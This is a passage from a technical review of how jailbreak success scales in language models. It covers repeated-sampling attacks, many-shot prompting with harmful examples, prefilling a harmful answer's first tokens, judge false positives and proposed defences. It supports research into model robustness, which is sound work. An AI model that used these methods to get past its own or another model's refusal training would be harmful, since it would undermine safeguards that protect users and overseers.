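For Llama 3.2 3B, the highest safe probability was close to 1 without an adversarial string and about 0.9 with one. A value of 0.9 corresponds to a μ̂ of about 0.105, at which the exponential factor alone falls to 0.5% after 50 attempts. Llama 3 8B and the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 also changed from slow growth in attack success without a string to a roughly exponential decline in attack failures with a strong one. An OpenAI model, which the paper calls GPT-Turbo-4.5 in one place and GPT-Turbo-3.5 in another,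 still followed the power law under attack. Both ν̂ and μ̂ tended to rise as the attack got stronger.

Halder and colleagues connect these results to spin glasses, magnetic materials whose atoms pull on one another in conflicting directions and can settle into many different arrangements. In their model, unsafe answers form one group of arrangements, and the adversarial text acts like a magnetic field that pulls the system towards that group. The curve is a power law when the field is weak and an exponential when it is strong. The match with real language models is qualitative, but the formula for the failure share does not depend on the analogy. It needs only the assumption about the safest requests.

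The evidence for the exponential also covers a narrow range. Once the failure share falls to about 1 in 1,000, the calculation reaches its numerical limit and the plotted curves turn straight again for that reason alone. The strings were general-purpose, so attacks tailored to a particular model might produce a larger μ̂.

### A drifting exponent

*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, September 2026) disputes both the power law and this account of how it ends. It mainly tests two open models, Qwen 2.5 with 3 and 7 billion parameters, on 400 harmful requests. Biroli varied each request by adding random noise to its embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a model converts its input tokens, rather than by changing letters. Each noisy version stands in for a rewording. For every request, he sampled 300 responses to each of 100 versions and, in a separate run, one response to each of 10,000 versions.

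A request's difficulty can be measured as −ln p, where p is its per-attempt rate. A rate of 1 in 100 has a difficulty of 4.6, and each further tenfold drop in the rate adds 2.3. Under a power law, each tenfold drop divides the share of requests at least that hard by the same factor. Biroli finds that difficulty looks more like a normal distribution (a bell curve), which makes the rates log-normal.

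A bell curve thins out faster and faster towards its ends. For the 7-billion-parameter model under one judge, Biroli estimates a mean difficulty of 4.40 and a standard deviation of 1.76. With those values, about 45% of requests have a rate below 1 in 100, 8% below 1 in 1,000 and 0.3% below 1 in 10,000. The share falls by a factor of 6 between the first two thresholds and by a factor of about 25 between the next two. Because harder requests become scarce this quickly, the failure share falls more and more steeply as attempts accumulate.

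Biroli reports that the exponent rises from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 at a few hundred, with no sign of levelling off. Neither end of that range is strong evidence against a constant exponent. Biroli measures the slope of the failure share (the share of requests still unbroken), while Hughes and colleagues fitted −log(ASR), and the two differ when most requests are unbroken. A straight line with b = 0.3 in Hughes and colleagues' plot has a slope of only 0.08 in the failure share when 90% of requests are unbroken, and 0.28 when 10% are. Biroli's exponent would therefore rise somewhat even if their power law were correct. The values above 2 apparently come from the smaller model under the more lenient judge, where a single request begins to dominate the average after about 100 attempts.

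The larger model provides a cleaner test because, up to 5,000 attempts, no single request accounted for more than half of its failure share. The table gives the exponent measured under two judges, IBM's Granite Guardian and the HarmBench classifier. For the HarmBench classifier, it also gives the values that Biroli's fitted curve predicts.

| Attempts | Exponent, Granite | Exponent, HarmBench | Biroli's prediction, HarmBench |
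|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| 300 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| 1,000 | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| 3,000 | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.63 |

A power law in Hughes and colleagues' form, fitted to the first 100 attempts and measured the same way, stays between 0.13 and 0.28, so the difference in definition explains only a small part of the rise.

### When the hardest request takes over

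Biroli explains the exponential end differently. A test set is finite, so one of its requests is the hardest. Once the others have almost certainly succeeded, the failure share depends only on that request and equals (1 − p)^k divided by the number of requests, where p is the request's chance of success on each attempt and k is the number of attempts. This is exponential in k, whatever distribution the requests came from.

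The hardest request takes over at roughly 1/p attempts, where p is its rate. Biroli checked this by drawing random subsets of his 400 requests. Each subset followed the general curve until its own hardest request took over, and larger subsets followed it for longer. A bend caused by the model should have stayed in the same place. With the smaller model, the full set reached the bend at about 100 attempts under Granite's labels. Under the HarmBench labels, he estimated that the bend was at about 20,000 attempts, beyond the 10,000 he made.

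This argument doesn't fully refute Halder and colleagues' result. In their experiments, the bend appeared when they strengthened the attack. Even in a finite set, a stronger attack can raise the rate of the hardest request, so that the exponential part of the curve starts after fewer samples. Biroli did not test such adversarial strings and says that his model does not describe attacks that improve a prompt step by step. The disagreement is about what would happen in an unlimited set of requests. Halder and colleagues' formula implies that under a strong attack no request's rate falls below some minimum, while Biroli's curve implies that there would always be a harder request. Deciding between them would require repeating the strong attacks on much larger test sets to see whether the bend moves.

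### From 100 rewordings to 10,000

Biroli fitted his curve to the results for 100 rewordings and predicted the failure share for up to 10,000. For comparison, he fitted SABER's Beta distribution and a plain power law to the same results. He reports the errors on a logarithmic scale, which the table converts into the typical factor by which each forecast was too high or too low. A factor of 1 means a perfect forecast, and 2 means a forecast of double or half the true failure share.

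| Model and judge | Biroli's curve | Beta distribution | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B, Granite | 1.22 | 1.64 | 20 |
| Qwen 3B, HarmBench | 1.04 | 1.55 | 2.62 |
| Qwen 3B, both judges agree | 1.05 | 1.25 | 1.72 |
| Qwen 7B, Granite | 1.23 | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Qwen 7B, HarmBench | 1.07 | 1.72 | 1.61 |
| Qwen 7B, both judges agree | 1.05 | 1.40 | 1.40 |

Biroli also fitted the curve to a random half of the 400 requests and applied it to the other half. The curve again did better than the Beta distribution under every set of labels.

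Errors in the failure share can look small in the attack success rate. For the smaller model under the HarmBench judge, Biroli gives a mean difficulty of 6.53 and a standard deviation of 1.16. The next table compares the resulting curve, from 1,000 attempts onwards, with a straight line that starts at the same point with the same slope.

| Attempts | Failure share, log-normal | Failure share, straight line | ASR, log-normal | ASR, straight line |
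|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30% | 30% | 70% | 70% |
| 10,000 | 1.8% | 5.4% | 98.2% | 94.6% |
| 100,000 | 0.008% | 0.95% | 99.99% | 99.05% |

At 10,000 attempts the two success rates differ by less than 4 points, about the size of Hughes and colleagues' average error on text. At 100,000 they differ by less than 1 point, while the failure shares differ by a factor of more than 100. Either curve can therefore be used to predict whether an attacker will usually succeed, but the two give very different answers about how many attempts the best-protected requests will withstand. A set of 400 requests is too small to show which answer is right, because 0.008% of 400 is far less than one request.

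Biroli's forecasts used 30,000 responses per request, 300 for each of 100 rewordings, to predict the outcome of 10,000. The result shows that the curve has the right shape for these models, but it does not yet give testers a method that needs few responses. SABER's main test needed only 100 responses per request.

It is also unclear whether the result carries over to leading commercial models. All of Biroli's models were open and had 3 to 9 billion parameters, and the run of 10,000 attempts covered only the two Qwen models. He set the noise strength so that a typical request succeeded on 1% to 5% of attempts, far more often than one would expect from a well-defended product. He also tried character changes like those of Hughes and colleagues on one model, using 100 requests with 100 rewordings each. Difficulty again looked normally distributed, but that run was too short to test the long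 forecast.

A further test with 200 HarmBench requests shows why resistant models are harder to study. Under the stricter labels, 86 to 135 of them never succeeded in 1,950 attempts. All the forecasting methods then came within about 10% of the measured failure share, so the data gave little basis for choosing between a power law and the alternatives.

### Judge error as a false floor

Suppose a model never complies, but the judge wrongly flags 0.1% of its refusals as harmful. After 10,000 attempts, the chance that a request has never been flagged is 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. In a set of 159 requests, the model will appear to have complied with practically every one.

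More generally, if the judge has a false-positive rate ε, a request with a true rate p appears to have a rate of ε + (1 − ε)p. Every request then appears to have a rate of at least ε, and the log-log curve bends downwards just as it would with a real noise floor. With ε at 0.1%, a request with a true rate of 1 in 100,000 looks almost the same as one that never succeeds. Nobody can tell the two apart from the growth curve, so somebody has to read the flagged answers.

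Biroli labelled a sample of 500 responses from the 3-billion-parameter model by hand, without seeing the judges' verdicts, and set aside 37 as unclear. Only 14% of the responses that Granite flagged were harmful, compared with 79% of those the HarmBench classifier flagged and 88% of those both flagged. In the main experiment, Granite flagged 4.4% of the responses, while HarmBench flagged 0.3% of the same responses.

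False alarms were especially common on the hardest requests, where they matter most. On the 20 hardest, only 2 of the 97 responses that Granite alone had flagged were harmful. Granite falsely flagged about 1.4% of all responses to these requests, well above the 0.3% that Biroli had estimated for the judge overall. The early exponential end under Granite's labels therefore reflects the judge's errors on the hardest requests more than the model's behaviour. This weakens it as an example of the finite-set effect, although the argument for that effect holds for any set of requests with fixed rates.

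Judges miss harmful answers too. Of 96 responses that both judges had passed, Biroli found 3 harmful. Both judges had passed about 3.8 million of the 4 million responses in that run, so the same share would mean roughly 120,000 missed harmful responses, about four times as many as the two judges together correctly flagged. An estimate based on three responses is very uncertain, but it shows that even the stricter labels may be far from the true rate. Biroli acknowledges that his fitted levels depend on the judge and are not rates of harm as a person would judge it. SABER has the same limitation, since it forecasts success as labelled by a particular judge. For random rewordings against Llama 3.1 8B, the success rate at 1,000 attempts is 97.6% with one judge and 88.0% with the other.

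Hughes and colleagues manually relabelled flagged responses to remove false alarms, but this made some curves level off too early because each run had already stopped when a response was flagged. They suggest using a judge with fewer false alarms and resuming each run where it stopped. Stopping at a flag does limit how many responses people have to read, however. In Biroli's long run on the smaller model, which never stopped early, Granite alone flagged about 174,000 responses.

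## Why do more examples in the context raise the rate?

Many-shot prompting changes the per-attempt rate p itself, so even a single request can become steadily more likely to succeed as examples are added. The power law for repeated attempts comes from averaging over easy and hard requests, so the many-shot curve needs a different explanation.

### What the 2024 experiments measured

Anil and colleagues at Anthropic ran most of their tests on Claude 2.0, a model from 2023. They used three kinds of prompts: harmful requests in four categories, yes/no questions about personality traits such as psychopathy, and harmless questions preceded by examples of an assistant insulting the user. A model without safety training wrote the example answers. The table gives the share of harmful requests that Claude 2.0 answered harmfully.

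| Shots | Violence and hate | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 64 | 13.7% | 36.7% | 33.2% | 31.3% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

Claude 2.0 also judged the responses, using about a dozen labelled examples. Its labels matched human labels on about 98% of 2,000 responses, so the values up to 8 shots could be judging errors. The later rise is far too large to be explained by such errors, and it had not levelled off when the prompts reached nearly 70,000 tokens.

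Other behaviours appeared after fewer shots. Claude 2.0 insulted the user in more than half of its answers after about 8 shots and in more than 90% after 256. On the psychopathy questions, Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B gave the psychopathic answer almost every time after about 128 shots.

The researchers also measured the probability of a harmful answer without sampling from the model. They took a stored harmful answer and added up the negative natural logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to each token in it. The sum is the answer's negative log-probability, measured in nats. A probability of one in a billion is 20.7 nats. Sampling would almost never produce an answer that rare, but this calculation can still show whether another example in the context makes it more likely.

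### The fitted formula

Anthropic found that the average negative log-probability falls with the number of shots n as

−E[log P(harmful response | n shots)] = C·n^(−α) + K.

E is the average over final questions and sets of examples. C sets the height of the curve, and the exponent α sets how fast it falls. K is the level that remains however many shots the prompt contains. If K is zero, the curve is a straight line on log-log axes, and the probability of the harmful response approaches 1 as shots are added. If K is positive, the curve flattens and the probability never rises above e^(−K). The formula held for all three kinds of question, in some cases up to hundreds of shots.

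The negative log-probability curve is based on the probability of particular stored answers. For the yes/no questions, this is exactly the probability of the behaviour, but for the harmful requests it is far lower than the probability of giving any harmful answer. The stored answers to those requests were long, and with up to 64 shots they still had negative log-probabilities of several hundred nats; 400 nats corresponds to a probability of about 10^(−174). Yet with 64 shots Claude 2.0 gave some harmful answer to between 14% and 37% of the requests. Part of the fall in the curve may also come from the model picking up the length and style of the example answers, which makes a stored answer more probable without making compliance more probable. *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (Agarwal, 2024) likewise found that this kind of measure is a limited guide to how well a model performs a task.

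Averaging logarithms causes another gap. If half of the requests have a per-attempt rate of 50% and the other half have a rate of one in a million, the average rate is 25%, but the average negative log-probability is 7.25 nats, which corresponds to a rate of 0.07%.

The measured rates follow a power law less closely than the log-probabilities do. For deception, the negative logarithm of the rate is 4.4 at 8 shots, 1.7 at 32 and 0.67 at 128, so each fourfold increase in shots divides it by about 2.6. For discrimination, it is divided by 1.9 between 8 and 32 shots and by 5.7 between 32 and 128. The values at 8 shots come from only a few responses, so some of this unevenness is due to chance.

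The simple formula also fails when there are no examples, because n^(−α) is not finite at n = 0. An appendix to the paper gives a bounded version, C·(1 + n/n_c)^(−α) + K, which is finite there and fits the first few shots better on the psychopathy questions. The constant n_c sets roughly how many shots come before the power law begins.

### A worked example

In an invented case, a model has only one harmful answer to give, and its negative log-probability is 40/√n nats.

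| Shots (n) | Negative log-probability | Per-attempt rate p |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| 4 | 20 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 16 | 10 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 64 | 5 | 0.7% |
| 256 | 2.5 | 8% |

Each fourfold increase in shots halves the negative log-probability, so the probability p becomes √p. Resampling with a single shot would take about 7,500 years on average to succeed, even at a million attempts per second. With 256 shots, it would take about twelve attempts.

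A tester who drew 100 responses at each length would probably see no harmful answers up to 16 shots, perhaps one at 64, and about eight at 256. The behaviour would seem to appear suddenly, although its log-probability had risen smoothly from the start. The rates for Claude 2.0 show the same pattern, staying near zero up to 8 shots and rising steeply after 16.

### The same law on harmless tasks

Language models can pick up a task from examples in their input without any change to their weights, which researchers call in-context learning. Anthropic repeated the log-probability measurements on six harmless question sets that test logic, general knowledge and common sense, using the model it later trained into Claude 2.0. The correct answers also became more probable along power laws as the number of examples grew.

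Many-shot prompting therefore probably exploits an ordinary ability of the model. If so, a defence that removed this ability would also make the model worse at following a user's legitimate examples.

Larger models generally needed fewer shots. Within the Claude 2.0 family, they had larger exponents, so each additional example had more effect. Anthropic sees this as a warning that the problem could grow with scale. However, the paper's appendix reports that for an older family of models with up to 52 billion parameters, a formula with the same exponent for every model size fitted two harmless question sets well. In that formula, size changed only the level towards which the curve fell. The formula did not fit the psychopathy questions, so the effect of size on the exponent seems to depend on the task.

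To show how a power law could arise, the researchers analysed a toy model. One component, an attention head, reads a signal from each of the n examples and passes on their average. The examples are random, so the average varies around its long-run value with a variance proportional to 1/n. If the rest of the network turns the average into a probability of success smoothly, the expected probability is

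p(n) ≈ p(∞) + c/n,

where c is a constant. The distance from the final value thus shrinks as a power law with exponent 1. A second version, in which the head also pays some attention to a fixed marker at the start of the text, gives the same exponent. The toy model cannot explain why the fitted exponents differed between models, and Anthropic left the test of whether real models work this way to later research.

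### Examples as evidence

A different account starts from uncertainty about what kind of text the model is continuing. The training data contain many kinds of speaker, and a prompt gives evidence about which one comes next. By Bayes' rule, the odds between two hypotheses about the speaker after n examples are the prior odds multiplied, once for each example, by the ratio of that example's probabilities under the two hypotheses.

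Suppose the prior odds are one to a million that the assistant in the text complies with everything, and each example is twice as likely if it does as if it doesn't. After 10 examples the odds are about one to a thousand, after 20 they are roughly even, and after 30 they are about a thousand to one. So even a very low starting probability delays the change by only a modest number of examples.

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derived a curve from this idea. With two hypotheses that have prior probabilities ρ₁ and ρ₂ and give each example the probabilities P₁ and P₂, the probability of the next example is

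(ρ₁·P₁^(sn+1) + ρ₂·P₂^(sn+1)) / (ρ₁·P₁^(sn) + ρ₂·P₂^(sn)).

This is an average of P₁ and P₂, weighted by how well each hypothesis accounts for the n examples so far. The constant s, estimated from the data, allows an example to count for more or less than one full Bayesian update.

They fitted the Bayesian formula to seven instruction-tuned models from the Gemma and Llama families, with 1 to 405 billion parameters. The tasks included reasoning questions, personality questions and a many-shot version of HarmBench. The formula's average error was 16.3% of the mean probability, compared with 16.8% for the power law, 16.4% for the bounded power law and 16.0% for an S-shaped logistic curve. Most of the differences were not statistically significant. The Bayesian formula did better at forecasting. When the researchers fitted each formula to the first 5% of the curve for small models trained on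 artificial data and predicted the rest, its error was 4.9%, against 6.2% for the power law.

Arora and colleagues also compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning, in which Meta trained it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. In the fitted curves, tuning lowered the prior probability of harmful behaviour, but the weight on that behaviour still rose close to its maximum with enough examples. They conclude that tuning made the model less likely to start behaving harmfully but left intact its ability to pick up the behaviour from examples. This conclusion rests on one pair of models and on a formula that fits no better than the alternatives, and they do not claim to have shown that language models are Bayesian.

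Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, give a more precise account of the tipping point. They assume that each further example adds less evidence than the one before. The log odds of the target behaviour after n examples are then

c + g·n^d,

where c is the prior log odds, g is the strength of the evidence and d is a number between 0 and 1. The probability follows an S-shaped curve in n^d and passes 50% when n = (−c/g)^(1/d). For illustration, with c = −10, g = 1 and d = 0.5, it is 0.7% after 25 examples, 50% after 100 and 99.3% after 225. If safety training lowered c to −20, the tipping point would move to 400 examples.

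After reproducing Anthropic's many-shot curves, they tested the formula on Llama 3.1 8B with yes/no questions about traits such as narcissism and Machiavellianism. They also changed the prior directly through activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's internal activations. Steering moved the curve left or right, as the formula predicts if steering adds a constant to c. For steering strengths left out of the fit, the predicted and measured probabilities had an average correlation of 0.98, and the predicted and measured tipping points had a correlation of 0.97.

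These results are averages over many prompts in fairly small models, and each test had one target behaviour and its opposite. The change may be less sharp for harmful requests, which allow many intermediate responses, such as vague or partial help.

The Bayesian curves and the power law give different predictions for very long prompts. In the illustration, the negative log-probability falls from 0.69 at 100 examples to 0.00005 at 400, whereas under a power law with exponent 0.5 it would fall only to 0.35. The similar errors in Arora and colleagues' comparison show that such curves are hard to tell apart over the lengths researchers have measured.

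### A theorem about long prompts

A year before the many-shot experiments, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, had used similar reasoning to prove that suitable prompts can overcome safety training under certain conditions. They write the distribution of text from a model without a prompt as a mixture,

P = w·P₋ + (1 − w)·P₊,

where P₋ is a badly behaved component, P₊ is a well-behaved one and w is the weight of the bad component. A scoring function rates every sentence from −1 for very bad to +1 for very good behaviour.

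The theorem has three assumptions:

- The weight w is greater than zero, however small.
- Whatever prompt comes first, the average score of text from P₋ is at most some negative value γ.
- Text from P₋ stays distinguishable from text from P₊. Each further sentence drawn from P₋ shifts the log odds towards P₋ by more than a fixed amount β on average.

Under these assumptions, for any small ε there is a prompt of

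(1/β)·(log(1/w) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

sentences after which the model's average score is below γ + ε. Such a prompt consists of sentences drawn from P₋. The log odds start near −log(1/w) and rise by at least β per sentence on average, so they reach zero after about log(1/w)/β sentences. The other terms cover the extra sentences that bring the average within ε of γ.

The required length grows only with the logarithm of 1/w, so making the bad component a thousand times rarer adds 6.9/β sentences. For models in the Llama family, Wolf and colleagues estimate that β is 5 to 20 and log(1/w) is 18 to 30, which puts w between about 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹³. With ε = 0.1, the formula gives a required length of one to seven sentences.

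They could not extract a real P₋ from a model, so they fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B to display bad behaviour and prompted the original model with the copy's text. Their fit implied a tipping point of about three sentences for the original, close to where its behaviour changed. This supports the mechanism, but a fine-tuned copy may differ from any component inside the original. They tested disagreeableness and hostility to immigration, and a model may withstand a much longer prompt before it gives instructions for serious harm. Claude 2.0 answered many of the harmful requests only after dozens of full dialogues in the prompt.

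The same paper extends the theorem to three kinds of protection. A protective text at the start of the context raises the required length in proportion to its own length. In a conversation, the model's earlier refusals become part of the context, so the user needs more text in total. If the developer draws several answers and shows only the best-behaved one, the required length grows by the natural logarithm of the number of answers, divided by β. With β = 10, choosing from 1,000 answers adds about 0.7 sentences.

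The result does not apply to a behaviour with w = 0. The softmax gives every token a positive probability, so any harmful text also has a positive probability, but this is not enough for the theorem. Its second assumption requires a component that stays badly behaved after every possible prompt, including one that contains arguments against the behaviour.

The argument depends equally on the third assumption. If the first sentence shifts the log odds by 5 and each later one by half as much as the one before, the total shift can never exceed 10. A component with log(1/w) = 18 would stay improbable however long the prompt became. Wolf and colleagues show that the result can still hold if the evidence per sentence declines as a power law, but the argument would fail if it declined as fast as in this example.

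Even when all three assumptions hold, the required prompt may be longer than the model can accept. The theorem also covers only the model's own output, so a separate filter could still block the prompt or the answer.

Wolf and colleagues conjecture that safety training may make a bad component rarer (lower w) but easier to single out with a prompt (higher β). In their tests, a model's β was about five times larger after safety training than before.

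### What defences change

A developer can try to change any of the three constants in Anthropic's formula. The next table shows the per-attempt rates for the earlier example under three hypothetical defences.

| Shots | No defence: 40/√n | C doubled: 80/√n | Exponent halved: 40/n^0.25 | K raised to 10: 40/√n + 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.005% | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 256 | 8% | 0.7% | 0.005% | 0.0004% |
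| 4,096 | 54% | 29% | 0.7% | 0.002% |

At 16 shots, the three defences give the same rate. By 4,096 shots, doubling C has lost most of its effect, while raising K keeps the rate below 1 in 20,000 no matter how many more shots follow.

In Anthropic's experiments, ordinary safety training acted like the first of these defences. As supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning went on, harmful answers became less probable at every number of shots, but the exponent did not fall. The researchers describe this as a change in the intercept, the height at which the fitted line starts. Reinforcement learning can also alter how sharply a model's probabilities concentrate, much as changing the temperature does, but the researchers found that this explained only a small part of the shift.

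They then trained models to give harmless responses to many-shot prompts with up to 10 examples, and tested them with up to 30. The intercept rose again, and the exponent hardly changed. Neither kind of training changed K significantly. Supervised fine-tuning did flatten the curve when the examples in the prompt were harmless, because the model already gave harmless answers without them.

A higher intercept may be enough protection for a model that accepts only short inputs, but it protects less as context windows grow, and other jailbreaks can lower it again. The targeted tests stopped at 30 shots, so they do not show directly that the exponent stays the same over hundreds of shots. The experiments also don't rule out that a different kind of training would work better. In Arora and colleagues' small artificial models, heavier training on pairs of preferred and rejected texts changed more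 than just the prior. It also reduced the probability of the preferred kind of text, so the model lost some of the behaviour the training was supposed to favour.

Changing the prompt before the model received it worked better. With 205 shots, the undefended success rate was 61%. Adding 20 examples of refusals at the start reduced it only to 54%, but adding a written warning before and after the prompt reduced it to 2% and also kept it low for shorter prompts. The paper's main text presents these as results for deception requests, but according to its appendix, the 256 test questions came from all the categories. The appendix is probably right, since 61% is closer to the average rate at 205 shots in the earlier table (59%) than to the rate for deception alone (73%).

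If examples count as evidence, the refusals should have had only a small effect, as they did, because there were 20 of them against 205 examples that pointed the other way. The warning's success is harder to explain by the number of examples, but it may work as a direct instruction about how to treat them. The published figure comes from prompts that nobody had adapted to get past the warning, and the researchers had not yet measured how much such warnings make the model refuse legitimate requests.

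### Length without harmful examples

In several of the results above, the content of the examples evidently mattered more than their length. Length alone might weaken refusals, for instance by disrupting the model's normal behaviour, but these results count against it as the main cause. Adding 20 refusals made the prompt longer and the success rate slightly lower. In another of Anthropic's tests, where the final request concerned deception, examples about discrimination alone had little effect, however many there were. Examples from all the categories except deception worked about as well as examples about deception itself.

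None of these comparisons replaced the harmful examples with the same amount of harmless text, so length may still have a smaller effect of its own. Arora and colleagues found that many models performed worse near the limit of their context window, and they excluded the last 10% of the window from their analysis. This deterioration could weaken refusals, but it could also make harmful answers less useful.

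### Imitation or an existing tendency

Hundreds of examples may simply teach the model the behaviour, in which case the result shows only that it imitates what it reads. The power laws on harmless tasks support this explanation, and tasks whose examples contradict what the model has learned support it more strongly. Bigelow and colleagues gave a model financial news sentences with the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative" switched around. The model learned the switched labels, and their formula described its progress about as well as it did for personality traits. The model is unlikely to have had a prior tendency to use those labels wrongly. The fitted "prior" for a harmful behaviour may therefore measure how hard it is to get a model to adopt a new pattern, whether or not the behaviour was already there. Agarwal also found that many examples can override biases from a model's earlier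 training and teach it numerical functions.

But copying cannot be the whole explanation. The examples do not contain the answer to the final request, so any correct details in the answer must come from the model's earlier training. In the personality tests, the answer that fits the trait is "yes" for half of the questions and "no" for the other half, so repeating one word would not work, and the model has to apply the trait to a new statement. Eight insulting replies are too few to teach a model how to insult people, but they were enough to make Claude 2.0 do so about half the time.

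The two tests on deception requests fit this reading. If the model had learned only the content of the examples, examples on other subjects should not have helped. Examples from one category suggest that the assistant complies with that kind of request, while varied examples suggest that it complies in general. In most categories, leaving out examples on the subject of the final request reduced the success rate, but the rate still rose with the number of examples.

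Many-shot results are therefore good evidence that safety training left the model's harmful ability in place and that examples can bring it out. They are much weaker evidence that the model tends towards harm without such examples. The log-probability at zero shots measures that tendency more directly, although for long answers it covers only the specific texts the researchers stored.

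## Does every harmful behaviour have a minimum probability?

In Anthropic's many-shot tests, the stored harmful answers often had probabilities with more than a hundred zeros after the decimal point, but none had a probability of exactly zero. The claim that any language model will give any harmful answer if people try often enough may mean only that no answer has zero probability, which is a fact about the softmax. It can also mean that a few unlikely words are enough to start a harmful answer, which is a finding about how refusal training works, or that every request succeeds on at least some fixed share of attempts, which is a prediction that growth curves can test.

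### Why no text has a probability of zero

If the temperature is above zero and the decoder does not exclude low-probability tokens, the softmax gives every token a positive probability. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so it is positive too. With unlimited attempts, any harmful answer is therefore certain to appear.

This argument explains nothing that researchers have observed. If each token of a 200-token answer has a probability of one in a million, the whole answer has a probability of 10⁻¹²⁰⁰. A computer that had sampled a trillion answers per second since the Big Bang would have produced only about 4 × 10²⁹. Many different texts would be harmful, but their combined probability would still be negligible if each were this unlikely. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰⁰ texts of that length, so even if all of them were harmful and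 each had this probability, the total would be only 10⁻²⁰⁰.

Hughes and colleagues found successes at rates of 1 in 10,000 and higher. For a 200-token answer to appear at a rate of 1 in 10,000, the tokens that keep it on course must have a combined probability averaging about 95.5% per step. Most of a successful harmful answer is therefore probable, given the text before it.

### Cutting off the tail

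Decoders that keep only a fixed number of tokens (top-k sampling) or a fixed share of the probability (top-p sampling) remove even the theoretical guarantee. They set the probability of every other token to zero and scale up the ones they keep. In the four-token example with probabilities of 63.7%, 20.2%, 14.2% and 1.9%, a 95% top-p cut-off removes the fourth token and raises the other three to 64.9%, 20.6% and 14.5%. If every harmful answer to a given wording contains at least one excluded token, repeated attempts with that wording will never produce one.

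A cut-off can also remove tokens that are not especially rare. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (Hewitt, Manning and Liang, 2022) gives the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, continuing the words "My name". GPT-2 gives "is" a probability of 96%, so a 95% cut-off excludes every other continuation, including sensible ones such as "was". If a model starts its answer to a harmful request with a particular refusal token 96% of the time, the same cut-off leaves only that opening. Harmful answers that followed other openings disappear, although the model itself has not changed. They can return if rewording the request lowers the refusal token's probability below 95%. Biroli used no cut-off, so his measured rates include the tail.

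Hewitt and colleagues also give the clearest formal account of where such a tail comes from. They treat the model's probabilities for the next token as a mixture,

P = λ·P* + (1 − λ)·Q,

where P* is the true distribution of human text, Q is a smoothing distribution that is nearly uniform over the vocabulary, and λ is a number close to 1 that can vary with the preceding text. The reason for the smoothing lies in training. A model incurs a loss of −log P for each token that actually occurs, and this loss is infinite if the model gave the token a probability of zero. The model therefore does better if it spreads a little probability over everything.

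Suppose that Q gives every token a probability within a small relative distance δ of 1/V, where V is the size of the vocabulary. A token that could never occur in human text at that point then has a probability of at most

(1 + δ)(1 − λ)/V.

With λ = 0.8 and a vocabulary of 50,000, this is about 4 in a million. As long as λ is below 1, every token also has a probability of at least (1 − δ)(1 − λ)/V. This is a strict noise floor for single tokens, but not for whole answers. An answer made entirely of tokens at this floor would have a probability of at most about 10⁻¹⁰⁸⁰.

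Random tokens do not usually form fluent text. Hewitt and colleagues show this with a 5-gram model, which is much simpler than a neural language model and predicts each word from the previous four. With uniform smoothing, its text becomes a string of unrelated words soon after the first word drawn from outside the true distribution, because the resulting sequence is not in the training data and only the smoothing determines the next word. Neural models handle unfamiliar text better and may recover from a stray word.

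Smoothing could still matter if one stray token were enough to turn a refusal into compliance. If that token has a probability of 4 in a million and a harmful answer follows it half the time, the per-attempt rate is 2 in a million, and an attacker needs about 350,000 attempts for a 50% chance of success. If any of a hundred such tokens had the same effect, the rate would be 1 in 5,000. However, the mixture is an idealised model of training on human text, and people sometimes answer harmful questions, so compliant openings are part of the true distribution. They are rare in a chatbot because of refusal training, which the mixture leaves out.

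### Safety training that is a few tokens deep

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that refusal training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. They tested models on 330 harmful instructions and used GPT-4 to judge the answers. Llama 2 7B Chat, a safety-trained model from Meta, began 96.1% of its answers with one of two stock refusals. The version without safety training answered 68.6% of the instructions harmfully, but this fell to 2.1% when the researchers started its answers with the most effective refusal opening. Because a model can continue a refusal even without safety training, refusal training can achieve a great deal by changing only the opening.

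To see whether training had done this, they measured how much the two versions' probabilities differed at each position of a harmful answer. The difference was large for the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards. In the extreme case, a model would give the first token of a harmful answer a probability of 0 but, once that token was in place, give each later token a probability of 1. Such a model would never produce the answer on its own, but would always complete it if someone supplied the first token.

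When the researchers supplied the first tokens of a harmful answer, Llama 2 7B Chat often continued it. They then trained the model further on 256 harmful instructions. Half of the training answers were ordinary refusals, and the other half began with up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer before changing to a refusal. The table shows the share of harmful answers before and after this recovery training.

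| Tokens of a harmful answer supplied | Original model | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

The per-attempt rate is p = q·r, where q is the probability that the answer opens without a refusal and r is the probability that it then turns out harmful. Suppose q is 1 in 1,000 and r is the value for five tokens. In the original model, p is about 1 in 2,400, and the chance that at least one of 10,000 attempts succeeds is 98.5%. After recovery training, p is about 1 in 36,000 and that chance falls to 24%. The length of the answer hardly affects either rate, so a 200-token text can have a rate of 1 in 2,400, whereas a chain of unlikely tokens would have a rate of 10⁻¹²⁰⁰.

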